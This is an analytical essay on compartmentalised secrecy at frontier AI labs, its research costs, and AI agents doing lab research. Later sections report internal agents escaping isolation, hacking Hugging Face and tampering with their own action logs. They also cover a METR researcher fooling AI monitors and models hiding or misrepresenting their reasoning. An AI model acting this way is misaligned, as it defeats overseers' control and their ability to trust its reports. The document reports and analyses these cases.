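| Level | Attacker the lab should be able to stop | What changes for researchers | Expected burden |
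|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skills, several days and $1,000 | Secure logins and protected laptops | Minimal |
| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Company-managed phones; sensitive results go only to teams that need them | Minimal |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, codewords, monitoring, no personal devices | Noticeable |
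| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's help | Offline networks, two-person access, limits on travel and remote work | Likely to reshape the organisation |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years, $1 billion and a state's help | Isolated sites, one compartment per person, possibly living on site | Severe |

Each level adds to the ones below it. The burden rises sharply after level 2, and even at level 5 a lab could only "plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

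A lab doesn't have to protect everything equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that guards its model weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. This could be a good trade-off, because strong protection for weights mostly restricts a few servers, while the same protection for insights would restrict conversations, documents and people.

### One question, asked at every level

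The study follows one imaginary request through all five levels. A training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr. Chen's team is deciding what training data to collect next, so she wants to know how the saving depends on the data mix.

At level 1 she messages a colleague, opens the training team's files and reads the whole recipe. At level 2 she cannot open the files, so she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the saving varies with the data. This process relies on trust and good judgement and needs no special software.

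At level 3 the two teams have codenames, separate non-disclosure agreements and lists of authorised members. The owner of the training compartment has to approve the request. A member of that compartment then writes a summary that omits the techniques and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. Because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before, the monitoring system raises an alert.

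Level 4 adds a second approver and a hidden mark that identifies Dr. Chen's copy. The compartments use separate encryption keys, so staff have to re-encrypt the summary on a special machine. If she quotes the summary in her own document, her computer applies the same export restrictions to that document.

At level 5 she doesn't know who works in the training compartment. She sends her question to administrators, who are allowed to see that a request exists but not its technical content. Two researchers in the other building write an answer, and a security officer reviews it. Staff then carry it on a storage device to a handover point under a two-person rule, and wipe the device afterwards.

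The story describes what a thief could obtain at each level, but not how long Dr. Chen waits for answers. Suppose an answer takes an hour at level 1 and a week at level 5, and her project needs ten answers, each depending on the one before. Her total wait grows from ten hours to ten weeks. She can do other work in the meantime, so the lab doesn't lose ten weeks of her labour, but the project still finishes late.

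Dr. Chen may lose more by missing information she doesn't know to ask for than by waiting. From level 2 upwards, she receives an answer to her question instead of the full recipe. If the saving really depends on the order in which the model sees the data, she might have noticed this in the full recipe, but a colleague summarizing the mix of data has no reason to mention it. She would think to ask only if something in the summary made her suspicious.

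### Rules for the working day

Researchers would hardly notice most level 1 measures. At level 2 they would use encrypted laptops and approved browser extensions, and stop sending sensitive results by text message or personal email. Sharing information only with people who need it is a bigger change in a lab where everyone is used to reading everything. It causes little disruption if managers know their colleagues' work well enough to tell who needs what information.

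A lab at level 3 would feel more like a defence contractor. Staff could not use their own devices or USB drives for research. They would clear their desks and whiteboards, and software would limit copying and screenshots. Security staff would make spot checks and look for unusual behaviour on the network. Engineers would review each piece of outside software and freeze its version, which would delay the free improvements the lab gets from projects such as PyTorch.

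At level 4, researchers would need approval for foreign travel and would have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure. They could work remotely only from approved offices. In the most sensitive areas, they would leave their phones outside, work without Wi-Fi and be searched on the way out. These rules would probably make it harder to hire people who can earn as much at a less restrictive lab, although the twenty experts did not try to estimate how many would refuse.

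Some level 4 measures could interfere with research. Security staff may give each group its own slightly altered training recipe, so that a leaked copy reveals its source. A researcher who trusted such a recipe could waste an expensive training run or draw the wrong conclusion. The lab could avoid this by altering only details that don't affect training, but it would need an expert to identify them. Level 4 also includes compulsory holidays and job rotation, so that a stand-in may notice misconduct. Rotation spreads tacit knowledge, which helps research, but it also increases the number of people who know each secret.

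The most restrictive rule at level 5 confines each person in the top compartments to one compartment, or to a closely related group. Moving to another requires a formal review and perhaps a cooling-off period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify this rule as especially hard on AI research. A lab would have to arrange its projects so that few people needed insights from more than one compartment. It might put network design, data and training into one large compartment. That would restore much of the conversation among researchers, as the fence did at Los Alamos, but anyone inside could leak a great deal.

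Level 5 also limits some insights to people cleared by one country's government and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. The Manhattan Project could not have used its British contingent under such a rule. A lab with researchers in both London and California would have to divide its most secret work by nationality as well as by subject.

At level 5, the lab also could not relax the rules in an emergency, even when systems are down. If a large training run fails at night and the one engineer who understands the fault belongs to another compartment, the chips may sit idle.

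### Is the trade worth it?

The experts thought that protecting insights required compartments and that people were a greater danger than clever hacking, and they largely agreed on which basic protections belong in the first two levels. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. Participants from ordinary cybersecurity doubted these were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against a foreign state.

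The sharpest disagreement was over measures that would harm productivity and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that security was necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks in a given organisation.

A simple calculation shows how people could agree on so much and still reach different conclusions. If a lab cares only about its lead, a compartment is worthwhile when

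delay it causes < reduction in the chance of a leak × lead that a leak would cost

If a compartment cuts the chance of a leak by 30 percentage points, and a leak would shorten the lab's lead by four months, the lab should accept a delay of at most 1.2 months. Someone who believes the figures are 50 percentage points and a year would accept a delay of up to six months. People with these different estimates could agree that the compartment would delay research by three months and still disagree about whether to create it.

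Most training methods give a company a lead only briefly, which supports the sceptics of compartments, because a leak can take away only what remains of that lead. The case for compartments is stronger if the insight would help a hostile government build something dangerous, since the harm would then go well beyond a lost lead. An expert from an intelligence agency is likely to be thinking of that danger, while a company's head of engineering is likely to be thinking of ordinary training methods.

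### Anthropic's compute multipliers

Anthropic had compartments when it was still small. In the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel asked the company's chief executive how it had kept its model designs from leaking. Amodei said Anthropic told people about a given "compute multiplier" only if they needed to know. A compute multiplier is an innovation that makes training more efficient, and so has the same effect as extra chips. He said very few people could leak all of these secrets, though more could leak one. The company had introduced the measures over the previous few months.

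Amodei told Patel that if everyone at a company of 1,000 people knew every secret, he could guarantee that it had a leaker and a spy. The arithmetic supports him even if nearly all employees are trustworthy. Suppose each has a 0.3% chance of leaking in a given year. The chance that at least one of 1,000 people does so is

1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 95%

If only 20 people know a secret, the chance that it leaks falls to about 6%. With ten secrets, each known to a different group of 20, the chance that at least one leaks is still 45%. But each leaker can then give away only one secret, instead of all ten as in the open company.

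Amodei gave no details of how this affected the research, and he was describing a company of roughly 150 people. At that size, a few senior researchers can know every multiplier and notice when two teams need to talk. A lab of several thousand would need more such people or have to rely on written rules. Amodei recommended the practice to other companies, so he evidently thought it was worth the trouble, though he also had an interest in making his own company sound secure.

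### OpenAI's tents

The best account of compartments going wrong is about OpenAI. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing several unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had adopted a policy called information tenting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could work only on projects they were specifically cleared for. While the company was developing o1, its first reasoning model, under the codename Strawberry, staff in shared parts of the office could discuss it only with colleagues who were cleared for the project.

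One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) says OpenAI's policy allegedly made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. All these accounts retell the same newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence. None of them says how much time OpenAI lost.

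The specific fault behind the complaint is that a single tent covers the whole project. Suppose the project has ten secrets and an engineer needs two of them. The lab must either admit the engineer, which reveals eight secrets unnecessarily, or keep the engineer out, which stops the engineer's work. Ten smaller compartments would be more secure and less disruptive, but somebody would have to keep ten lists and understand the work well enough to decide who belonged on each.

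OpenAI seems to have moved in that direction. The same source told the newspaper that, over time, "more people are being read in on the things they need", without learning about other things. Evidently the company was able to make its compartments less disruptive without abolishing them. A lab that introduces compartments for the first time can therefore expect the early months to be worse than later ones.

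The tent around o1 did not stop OpenAI from being the first company to release a reasoning model, and it may have helped keep the work private until then. Rivals followed within months, after the release had shown them that the idea worked. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether o1 would have appeared sooner without the tent.

By 2025 OpenAI was combining measures from different RAND security levels. Its tents resemble the formal compartments of level 3, while fingerprint scanners and computers with no internet connection appear at level 4. OpenAI told reporters that the changes were part of a wider investment in security, not a response to any single incident. But according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, a person close to OpenAI's security team said that DeepSeek's alleged copying of the company's models had "prompted OpenAI to be much more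 rigorous". Tents do little to stop distillation, the method DeepSeek was accused of using.

French-Owen's account is less negative. Gizmodo reports that he found information divided among separate Slack workspaces with layers of permissions, yet his team launched Codex, a programming tool, in seven weeks. The team had fewer than twenty members, who often worked late into the night and built on models that OpenAI already had. A team that small can fit inside one compartment. His experience suggests that compartments do little harm to a small project that needs few secrets from elsewhere, but it doesn't show how they affect the training of a new frontier model.

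### A six-week delay in 2026

The clearest example of a lab giving up time for security came in November 2026, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage giving the main reasons, which were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

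This shows that a lab will accept a visible delay for protection. The delay does not measure how much compartments slow research, because the security work concerned weights, which are easier to isolate than insights, and part of the time was for alignment. Smaller experiments continued during the six weeks, so research did not stop. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, which would affect its speed.

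### How to measure the slowdown

No lab or outside researcher appears to have published a measurement of how much compartments slow AI research. Even how to protect algorithmic secrets well is an open question, one of about 400 that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists.

A lab could measure much of the cost from records it already keeps. Messages and access requests show how long people wait for answers from other teams. Experiment logs show whether two compartments ran nearly the same test. The lab could also record how long a successful idea takes to reach the main training run. With these figures it could make a rough estimate using Greenblatt's formula for software progress. If waiting wasted 15% of researchers' effort and duplicated tests wasted 5% of research compute, then

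0.85^0.55 × 0.95^0.45 ≈ 0.89

and progress would be about 11% slower. The percentages are invented, and the formula leaves out the ideas that nobody had because the right two people never talked.

To isolate the effect of compartments, the lab would need a comparison. Suppose that the average time from proposing an experiment to getting a result rises from 10 days to 14 in teams that have just moved into compartments. Over the same period it rises from 10 days to 11 in teams that have not, perhaps because chips are scarce. Then

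cost of compartments = (14 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 3 days

This comparison fails if the two groups differ in other ways, as they usually would. A lab puts its most important projects into compartments first and also gives them the best staff and the most chips, which could hide the whole delay. The lab could avoid this problem by moving teams into compartments gradually and in random order. When OpenAI loosened its tents, it could also have compared the same projects before and after the change.

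Labs have little reason to publish such results, because a large figure would embarrass the company and rivals might learn something from it about how the company works. An outside evaluator with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 could study how much internal secrecy was slowing a lab's research and report the answer as a single percentage, without describing any of the methods behind it.

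## Does secrecy become cheaper when AI systems do the research?

Compartments slow research largely because people have to wait for one another, and an AI lab can now replace some of those people with copies of its own model. No earlier secret programme could replace its researchers with what it built. For the Manhattan Project, Groves had to recruit thousands of people, any of whom might leak, quit or complain.

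### Fewer people who need to know

If each person who knows a training method has a 0.3% chance of leaking it in a given year, a method that 200 people know has about a 45% chance of leaking within a year. If AI agents take over most of the work and only 40 people still need to know the method, the chance falls to about 11%.

Agents are also easier to control than people. A lab can record everything an agent writes, limit its network access and delete its working notes when the job ends. A person who leaves keeps what they know, as Condon did when he went back to Westinghouse. An agent doesn't need publications for its career, and a rival cannot recruit it. A lab with fewer researchers therefore spends less on extra pay for keeping its work secret and has fewer departures to worry about.

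But a thief who copies the model's weights can run as many AI researchers as their chips allow. If the lab trained the model on its own code and internal documents, the thief may also get some of the lab's insights. The lab may still be better off using AI researchers, because weights are easier to guard than employees' memories.

A lab that hires fewer people gets fewer ideas from other labs, because new employees bring those ideas with them. Thousands of copies of one AI model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

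### How much of the work AI does

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, compiles the labs' own figures. Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time, and AI "led" 26% of the company's research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that an agent did most of a task from a general request, while people supervised, corrected and approved the work. OpenAI's research staff used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

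These figures measure activity, and an agent can write a lot of code that nobody needs. METR tried to measure the effect on progress in its autumn study of Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR used staff interviews and about eleven weeks of company data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was much of the reason. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so the true speed-up could be modest.

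*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. A junior research scientist on $350,000 a year costs about $1,350 per working day, so the heaviest users spent about 17 times that much. At such prices, agents can reduce the number of people who know a secret without reducing the cost of research.

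### From writing code to choosing a direction

A handful of people could run a secret research programme only if AI agents could do more than write code. Somebody also has to choose which problems are worth studying and design the experiments.

Agents already seem good at designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and had a separate agent write all the code, so that programming skill would not affect the result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best human expert on each task (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. Each attempt could use at most 40 hours on one H100 chip, about a tenth of the compute that went into developing FlashAttention. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether a model would recognise a technique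 that helps only in very large runs.

Models do worse when success is hard to check. In November 2026, METR published new tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can quickly check an answer, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't yet, on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. The labs' unreleased models may be better at such tasks than the public ones METR tested.

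The labs describe a similar division of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said that the company had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people contributed little except the direction.

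Agents replace junior engineers first, and many of those engineers know only part of a method. The senior researchers who choose directions know far more of the lab's secrets, and rivals try hardest to hire them. Cutting the group from 200 people to 40 would reduce the danger by less than the leak calculation suggests, because the remaining 40 would know the most.

### Agents and compartments

An AI assistant could make compartments much less disruptive. In the RAND study's story of Dr. Chen, an assistant cleared for both compartments could read the whole recipe, answer her in seconds and tell her that the order of the data matters. It could also warn two teams that they were about to run the same experiment.

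The same assistant could leak the recipe a little at a time. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility in a million, because 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million. To prevent this, the lab would have to limit or review the questions, which would bring back some of the delay. A trick that works on one copy of the assistant will probably work on the others.

Agents may also cross barriers without anyone asking them to. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI told about 1,200 internal agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. These agents were doing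 hacking tests, so ordinary research agents might be less inclined to look for a way out. Still, telling agents to work separately isn't enough to keep them in compartments.

Labs rely mostly on other AI systems to monitor their agents. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. For METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. Monitors can read a model's written reasoning, so they should be able to catch a misbehaving model as long as it reasons openly in text.

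Researchers could not use an assistant hosted elsewhere on the offline networks that RAND's stricter security levels require. A frontier lab could install a copy of its own model inside each compartment, which would require extra chips. But each copy would have no information from the other compartments, so it could not answer Dr. Chen's question or prevent duplicated experiments.

Waiting for human approval also slows research more when agents do the work. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. In a one-hour session, that is 12 minutes of work and 48 of waiting. If compartment rules made people take 25% longer to reply, the session would last 72 minutes, an increase of 20%. For a human engineer who works for 40 hours on a task and waits for 8, the same slowdown would add two hours, or about 4%.

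### Chips still limit the experiments

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match human experts at AI research, one frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if running costs stayed the same. Frontier companies employ thousands. With that much labour available, losing a few outside recruits would make little difference to a lab.

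The agents would still need compute for their experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the research labour with the same compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. If running the extra agents used a third of the compute previously available for experiments, progress would be just under three times as fast.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this limit mixed. The little data available suggests that better software could not keep speeding up progress by itself if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. The largest runs can also take three months or more, no matter how many AI agents a lab has.

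This changes which drawbacks of secrecy matter most. A lab with plenty of agents can tolerate wasting some of their effort, but it can't spare the chip time that duplicated tests use. It therefore has good reason to share records of its experiments, including failed ones, across compartments, even though such records leak easily.

### Will labs keep their best models to themselves?

A lab that can use a model as a researcher may prefer not to sell it. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven were current or former staff of frontier companies. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected labs to keep research-capable models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would vary by company.

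The table shows how many of the 25 interviews included each argument.

| For keeping the model internal | Interviews | For releasing it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers might include competitors, who would speed up too | 12 | The lab needs revenue and investors | 10 |
| Serving customers uses compute that research needs | 10 | Governments might step in | 7 |
| Release lets others copy or misuse its abilities | 6 | The company's business model or culture favours release | 6 |
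| | | Customers know uses that the lab does not | 4 |
| | | The knowledge would spread anyway | 3 |

One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might produce research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. A startup founder thought secret models were less likely than people assume, because labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Several people expected labs to compromise by using their strongest models internally and selling weaker versions.

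The interviews are useful mainly for these arguments. Field and colleagues interviewed only 25 of the 182 people they invited, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviews also took place when agents did less of the labs' work than they do now.

By November 2026 safety had become a more pressing reason to hold models back. Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading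 version of it, which would weaken the monitoring that METR tested.

The sources are unnamed, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But if the sources are right, a lab may end up with a secret model that excludes its rivals, even if it didn't choose secrecy for competitive reasons.

### What an internal model costs

Revenue is the largest loss from keeping models internal. Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so if it withdrew every product and gave those chips to its researchers, research compute would grow by about half at most. By Greenblatt's formula, progress would be about 20% faster if all the extra compute went to experiments, but the company would lose the income that helps pay for its next chips. It would lose much less if it sold last year's model and kept only the newest one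 internal, unless a rival sold something better.

An internal model also gets less varied feedback, because a lab's own staff use it mostly for code and research, while customers bring problems from medicine, law and many other fields. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that AI companies have much less expertise outside their own field. A lab could get some of this varied feedback by giving a few hospitals or engineering firms limited access.

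Outside testing is easier to keep under secrecy. Companies normally publish safety reports on a model when they release it, so they may not publish one for a model they use only internally. But METR's pilot study in early 2026 covered the most capable internal models at four companies, which shows that labs can invite outside evaluators to test a model without selling it. A few invited testers will still miss problems that millions of users would find.

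Withholding a model also doesn't remove its dangers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased models.

### Could a lab pull far ahead in secret?

The argument that secrecy could become cheaper depends on a feedback loop in which better models do better research, which produces better models. A lab that keeps its models internal prevents rivals from using or distilling them. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half if past returns to research effort continued and nothing else slowed it. A three-month head start would then be worth two and a half years of progress at today's pace. They think the productivity gains so far are too small to start this process, though newer systems are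 probably approaching the level needed.

Outsiders might not notice the acceleration in time. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's acceleration is hard to see in its public models and becomes clear only when METR includes the unreleased ones. Official statements may not help much either. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that it had passed that mark, and that METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's figures.

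Rivals also have agents, though, and a lead grows only if one lab speeds up more than the others. Suppose two labs start level and one works at twice the old pace for a year. The other falls behind by 12 months of old-pace progress if it stays at the old pace, but by only 2.4 months if it works at 1.8 times that pace. OpenAI and Anthropic both report heavy use of agents, so the second case seems closer to the present.

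A lab would also struggle to hide its success for long. It would need enormous data centres and somebody to pay for them, and some of its remaining staff might warn the public, especially if they already doubted that the model was safe. Labs also like to publicise their achievements. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Announcing the proof showed Anthropic's rivals what the model could do.

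## Do labs lose more from isolation than rivals lose from exclusion?

A secretive lab accepts slower research in return for slowing its rivals. Nobody has measured either effect well, but we can calculate how large each would have to be for the lab to benefit. The result depends heavily on whether rivals copy the lab's work or make their own discoveries.

### Copiers and independent rivals

All the numbers in this example are invented. An open lab makes one month of progress every month, and copiers reproduce its results three months later. The lab then turns secretive. Its research slows by 10%, and copiers now need five months. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, its lead over them is:

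lead = pace × copiers' lag

when open: 1 × 3 = 3 months

when secret: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 months

The lab gains a month and a half. A slowdown of 40% would cancel the gain, because 0.6 × 5 = 3. More generally, secrecy lengthens the lead over copiers if

slowdown < 1 − (lag when open ÷ lag when secret)

The copiers lose more than the lab, because they learn later and also follow a lab that now moves more slowly. After a year, secrecy has set the lab back 1.2 months and the copiers 2.7 months, compared with where each would have been if the lab had stayed open.

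A rival that makes all its own discoveries loses nothing when the lab stops publishing. It makes twelve months of progress in a year while the lab makes 10.8, so the lab falls behind by 1.2 months a year, or 3.6 months in three years. The lab's lead over copiers stops growing once the longer lag has taken effect. After fifteen months, the lab has lost as much ground to the independent rival as it gained on the copiers.

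The table varies both numbers but still assumes that copiers would need three months if the lab were open. Leads and losses are in months of progress at the old pace.

| Slowdown | Lead if copiers need 4 months | Lead if copiers need 5 months | Lead if copiers need 8 months | Lost each year to an independent rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.96 | 4.95 | 7.92 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
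| 25% | 3.0 | 3.75 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The lags researchers have measured, such as the four months by which open-weight models trailed in May 2026, belong in the secret columns because the leading labs were already keeping their methods secret. If copiers of a fully open lab would still need three months to train a model, secrecy currently adds only one month to the labs' lead, and a 25% slowdown would cancel that gain.

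Extra months of lead also help a lab less when copiers are already far behind. If secrecy lengthened their lag from twelve months to fourteen, a slowdown of just over 14% in the lab's own research would cancel the gain.

Most competitors of a frontier lab fall between the two types, since they do their own research and borrow what they can. Suppose a lab's secrecy slows such a rival by 4%. If the lab only declines to publish, and this slows its own work by 1%, it gains about 0.4 months on the rival each year. If it also builds compartments, and its own work slows by 10%, it loses about 0.7 months a year. The compartments would have to slow the rival by another 6 percentage points for the lab to break even.

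The calculation treats the lag as constant, although leaks cause sudden losses. It also assumes that copiers never overtake the lab, that the lab earns the same revenue at any pace, and that other labs don't respond by publishing less. It covers only leads, not how soon anyone gets a useful result. The size of the slowdown is unknown because no lab has published a measurement of how much its compartments slow research.

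### Reading without publishing

A lab that only stops publishing can expect a small slowdown, because it can still read everyone else's work. Suppose ten labs each find ten useful ideas a year, with no overlap. If all of them publish, each has 100 ideas to use. If one stops, it still has 100 and the others have 90. If five stop, the closed labs have 60 each and the open ones have 50. A closed lab always has ten more ideas than an open one, but if all ten close, each has only its own ten.

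In this example, a lab that closes loses ideas only when other labs close too. If three more labs follow its lead, its supply falls from 100 ideas to 70, ten of its own and 60 from the labs that are still open. A leading lab's loss from isolation therefore depends partly on how many others imitate it, which it can't know in advance.

In reality the supply would shrink less, because labs often have the same ideas, employees move between them and universities keep publishing. Old papers would also remain available, so companies could all still build transformers even if they all stopped publishing.

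*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how much a closed lab can take from public work. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published training recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data were equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute, and six years of better recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. If the gains multiply, training with public data and recipes became about 44 times as efficient over the six years, almost doubling in efficiency each year. A company that published nothing in that time could still have used all of these improvements.

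The models were tiny, trained with a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and Patel and Han tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Techniques that help only at large scale would have shown little benefit in these tests. The result also doesn't measure how much better the labs' private recipes and data were.

Data's large share of progress matters because a departing researcher can remember an idea but not a trillion words of carefully selected text. If companies stop releasing datasets, less of that progress will reach others through gossip and hiring. Companies appear to be disclosing less. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reported on a study that found the industry was withholding key information.

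A lab also needs capable researchers to use what it reads, and those at a closed lab may understand a published method less well than the people who helped develop it. But many scientists at frontier labs did open research until recently, so this disadvantage probably grows slowly.

### Companies that publish anyway

DeepSeek published methods that a secretive company would have kept to itself. One of them, multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces the memory a model uses when generating text. A model normally stores the keys and values of every earlier token, which take up a lot of space in a long text. MLA stores a compressed version and recovers from it the information needed to compute attention.

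Another, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. Older methods often train a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a problem. With GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns credit according to how it compares with the group:

credit = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

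If two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a credit of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. The formula fits on one line, and anyone could copy it once DeepSeek published it.

Other open developers have copied DeepSeek. Moonshot, for example, used DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention in Kimi K2, released in July 2025. Evidence about closed labs is weaker because they seldom disclose what they borrow. Epoch AI points out that large labs still follow the academic literature, presumably because they find useful ideas there, but it doesn't trace a particular method from an open model into a closed one. Before Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, The Information reported that the company planned to borrow techniques from DeepSeek,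 including mixture of experts. Google researchers had published on that design years earlier, so even this example doesn't clearly show what Meta learned from DeepSeek.

One company's publication can also expose another's secret. When DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI had not published those ideas, but every lab could now read them in DeepSeek's paper. A company cannot control whether a rival publishes the same discovery, and a rival that is behind has less reason to keep it secret.

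A company behind the frontier gives up little by publishing, since the leaders probably know most of its methods already, and it can gain customers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July 2026 that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Epoch AI warns that such rankings can mislead because most Claude users, for example, probably don't go through OpenRouter.

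Free models had become useful for paid work by August 2026. SemiAnalysis wrote that month that hardly anyone had used R1 for economically valuable tasks, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do much of the programming and agent work that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that a cheaper model is good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to fifty times less.

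Cheap open models make a closed lab's secrets less valuable, even if none of them leak. An investor quoted by Axios expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. If that happens, a lab with secrets that improve the best model will earn money from them mainly on the remaining 5%. Customers may pay the most for those requests, so the lab could lose a much smaller share of its revenue than of its traffic.

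Some companies have other reasons to be open. Nvidia releases models because people who use them need chips. Meta, which earns its money from advertising, could also afford to give models away. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that outside developers would improve the company's models and that public scrutiny would make them safer. He also thought the field was so competitive that releasing one model would not give away a large advantage for long.

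Meta later moved away from this position. In April 2026, Epoch AI described reports that Meta had discussed dropping its open-weight Behemoth model for a closed one, and that its next model, Avocado, would be closed. Meta then said it planned to offer open versions "eventually". Alibaba, which had released many open-weight models, also showed signs of moving towards closed ones. Baidu did the opposite, giving up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and citing DeepSeek as a reason.

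These changes partly fit the idea that companies publish when they are behind and stop when they have a lead to protect. Baidu opened its models while others were ahead of it, and Alibaba became more cautious as its models improved. Meta fits less well, because it turned away from openness while its models were performing poorly. But it was also spending heavily on a new research team, so it may have been protecting a lead it hoped to gain. Epoch AI also cites government strategy and chief executives' beliefs as causes, and three companies are too few to separate the effects of each.

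All three decisions mainly concerned weights. A company that releases weights shows others the network's design and lets them adapt the finished model, but it can keep its training data and much of its training method secret. DeepSeek released its weights and also explained its methods in detail, which did more to reduce what its rivals lost by being excluded.

### Bostrom's argument about leads

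In the 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. He worried most about the period when developers come close to very powerful AI.

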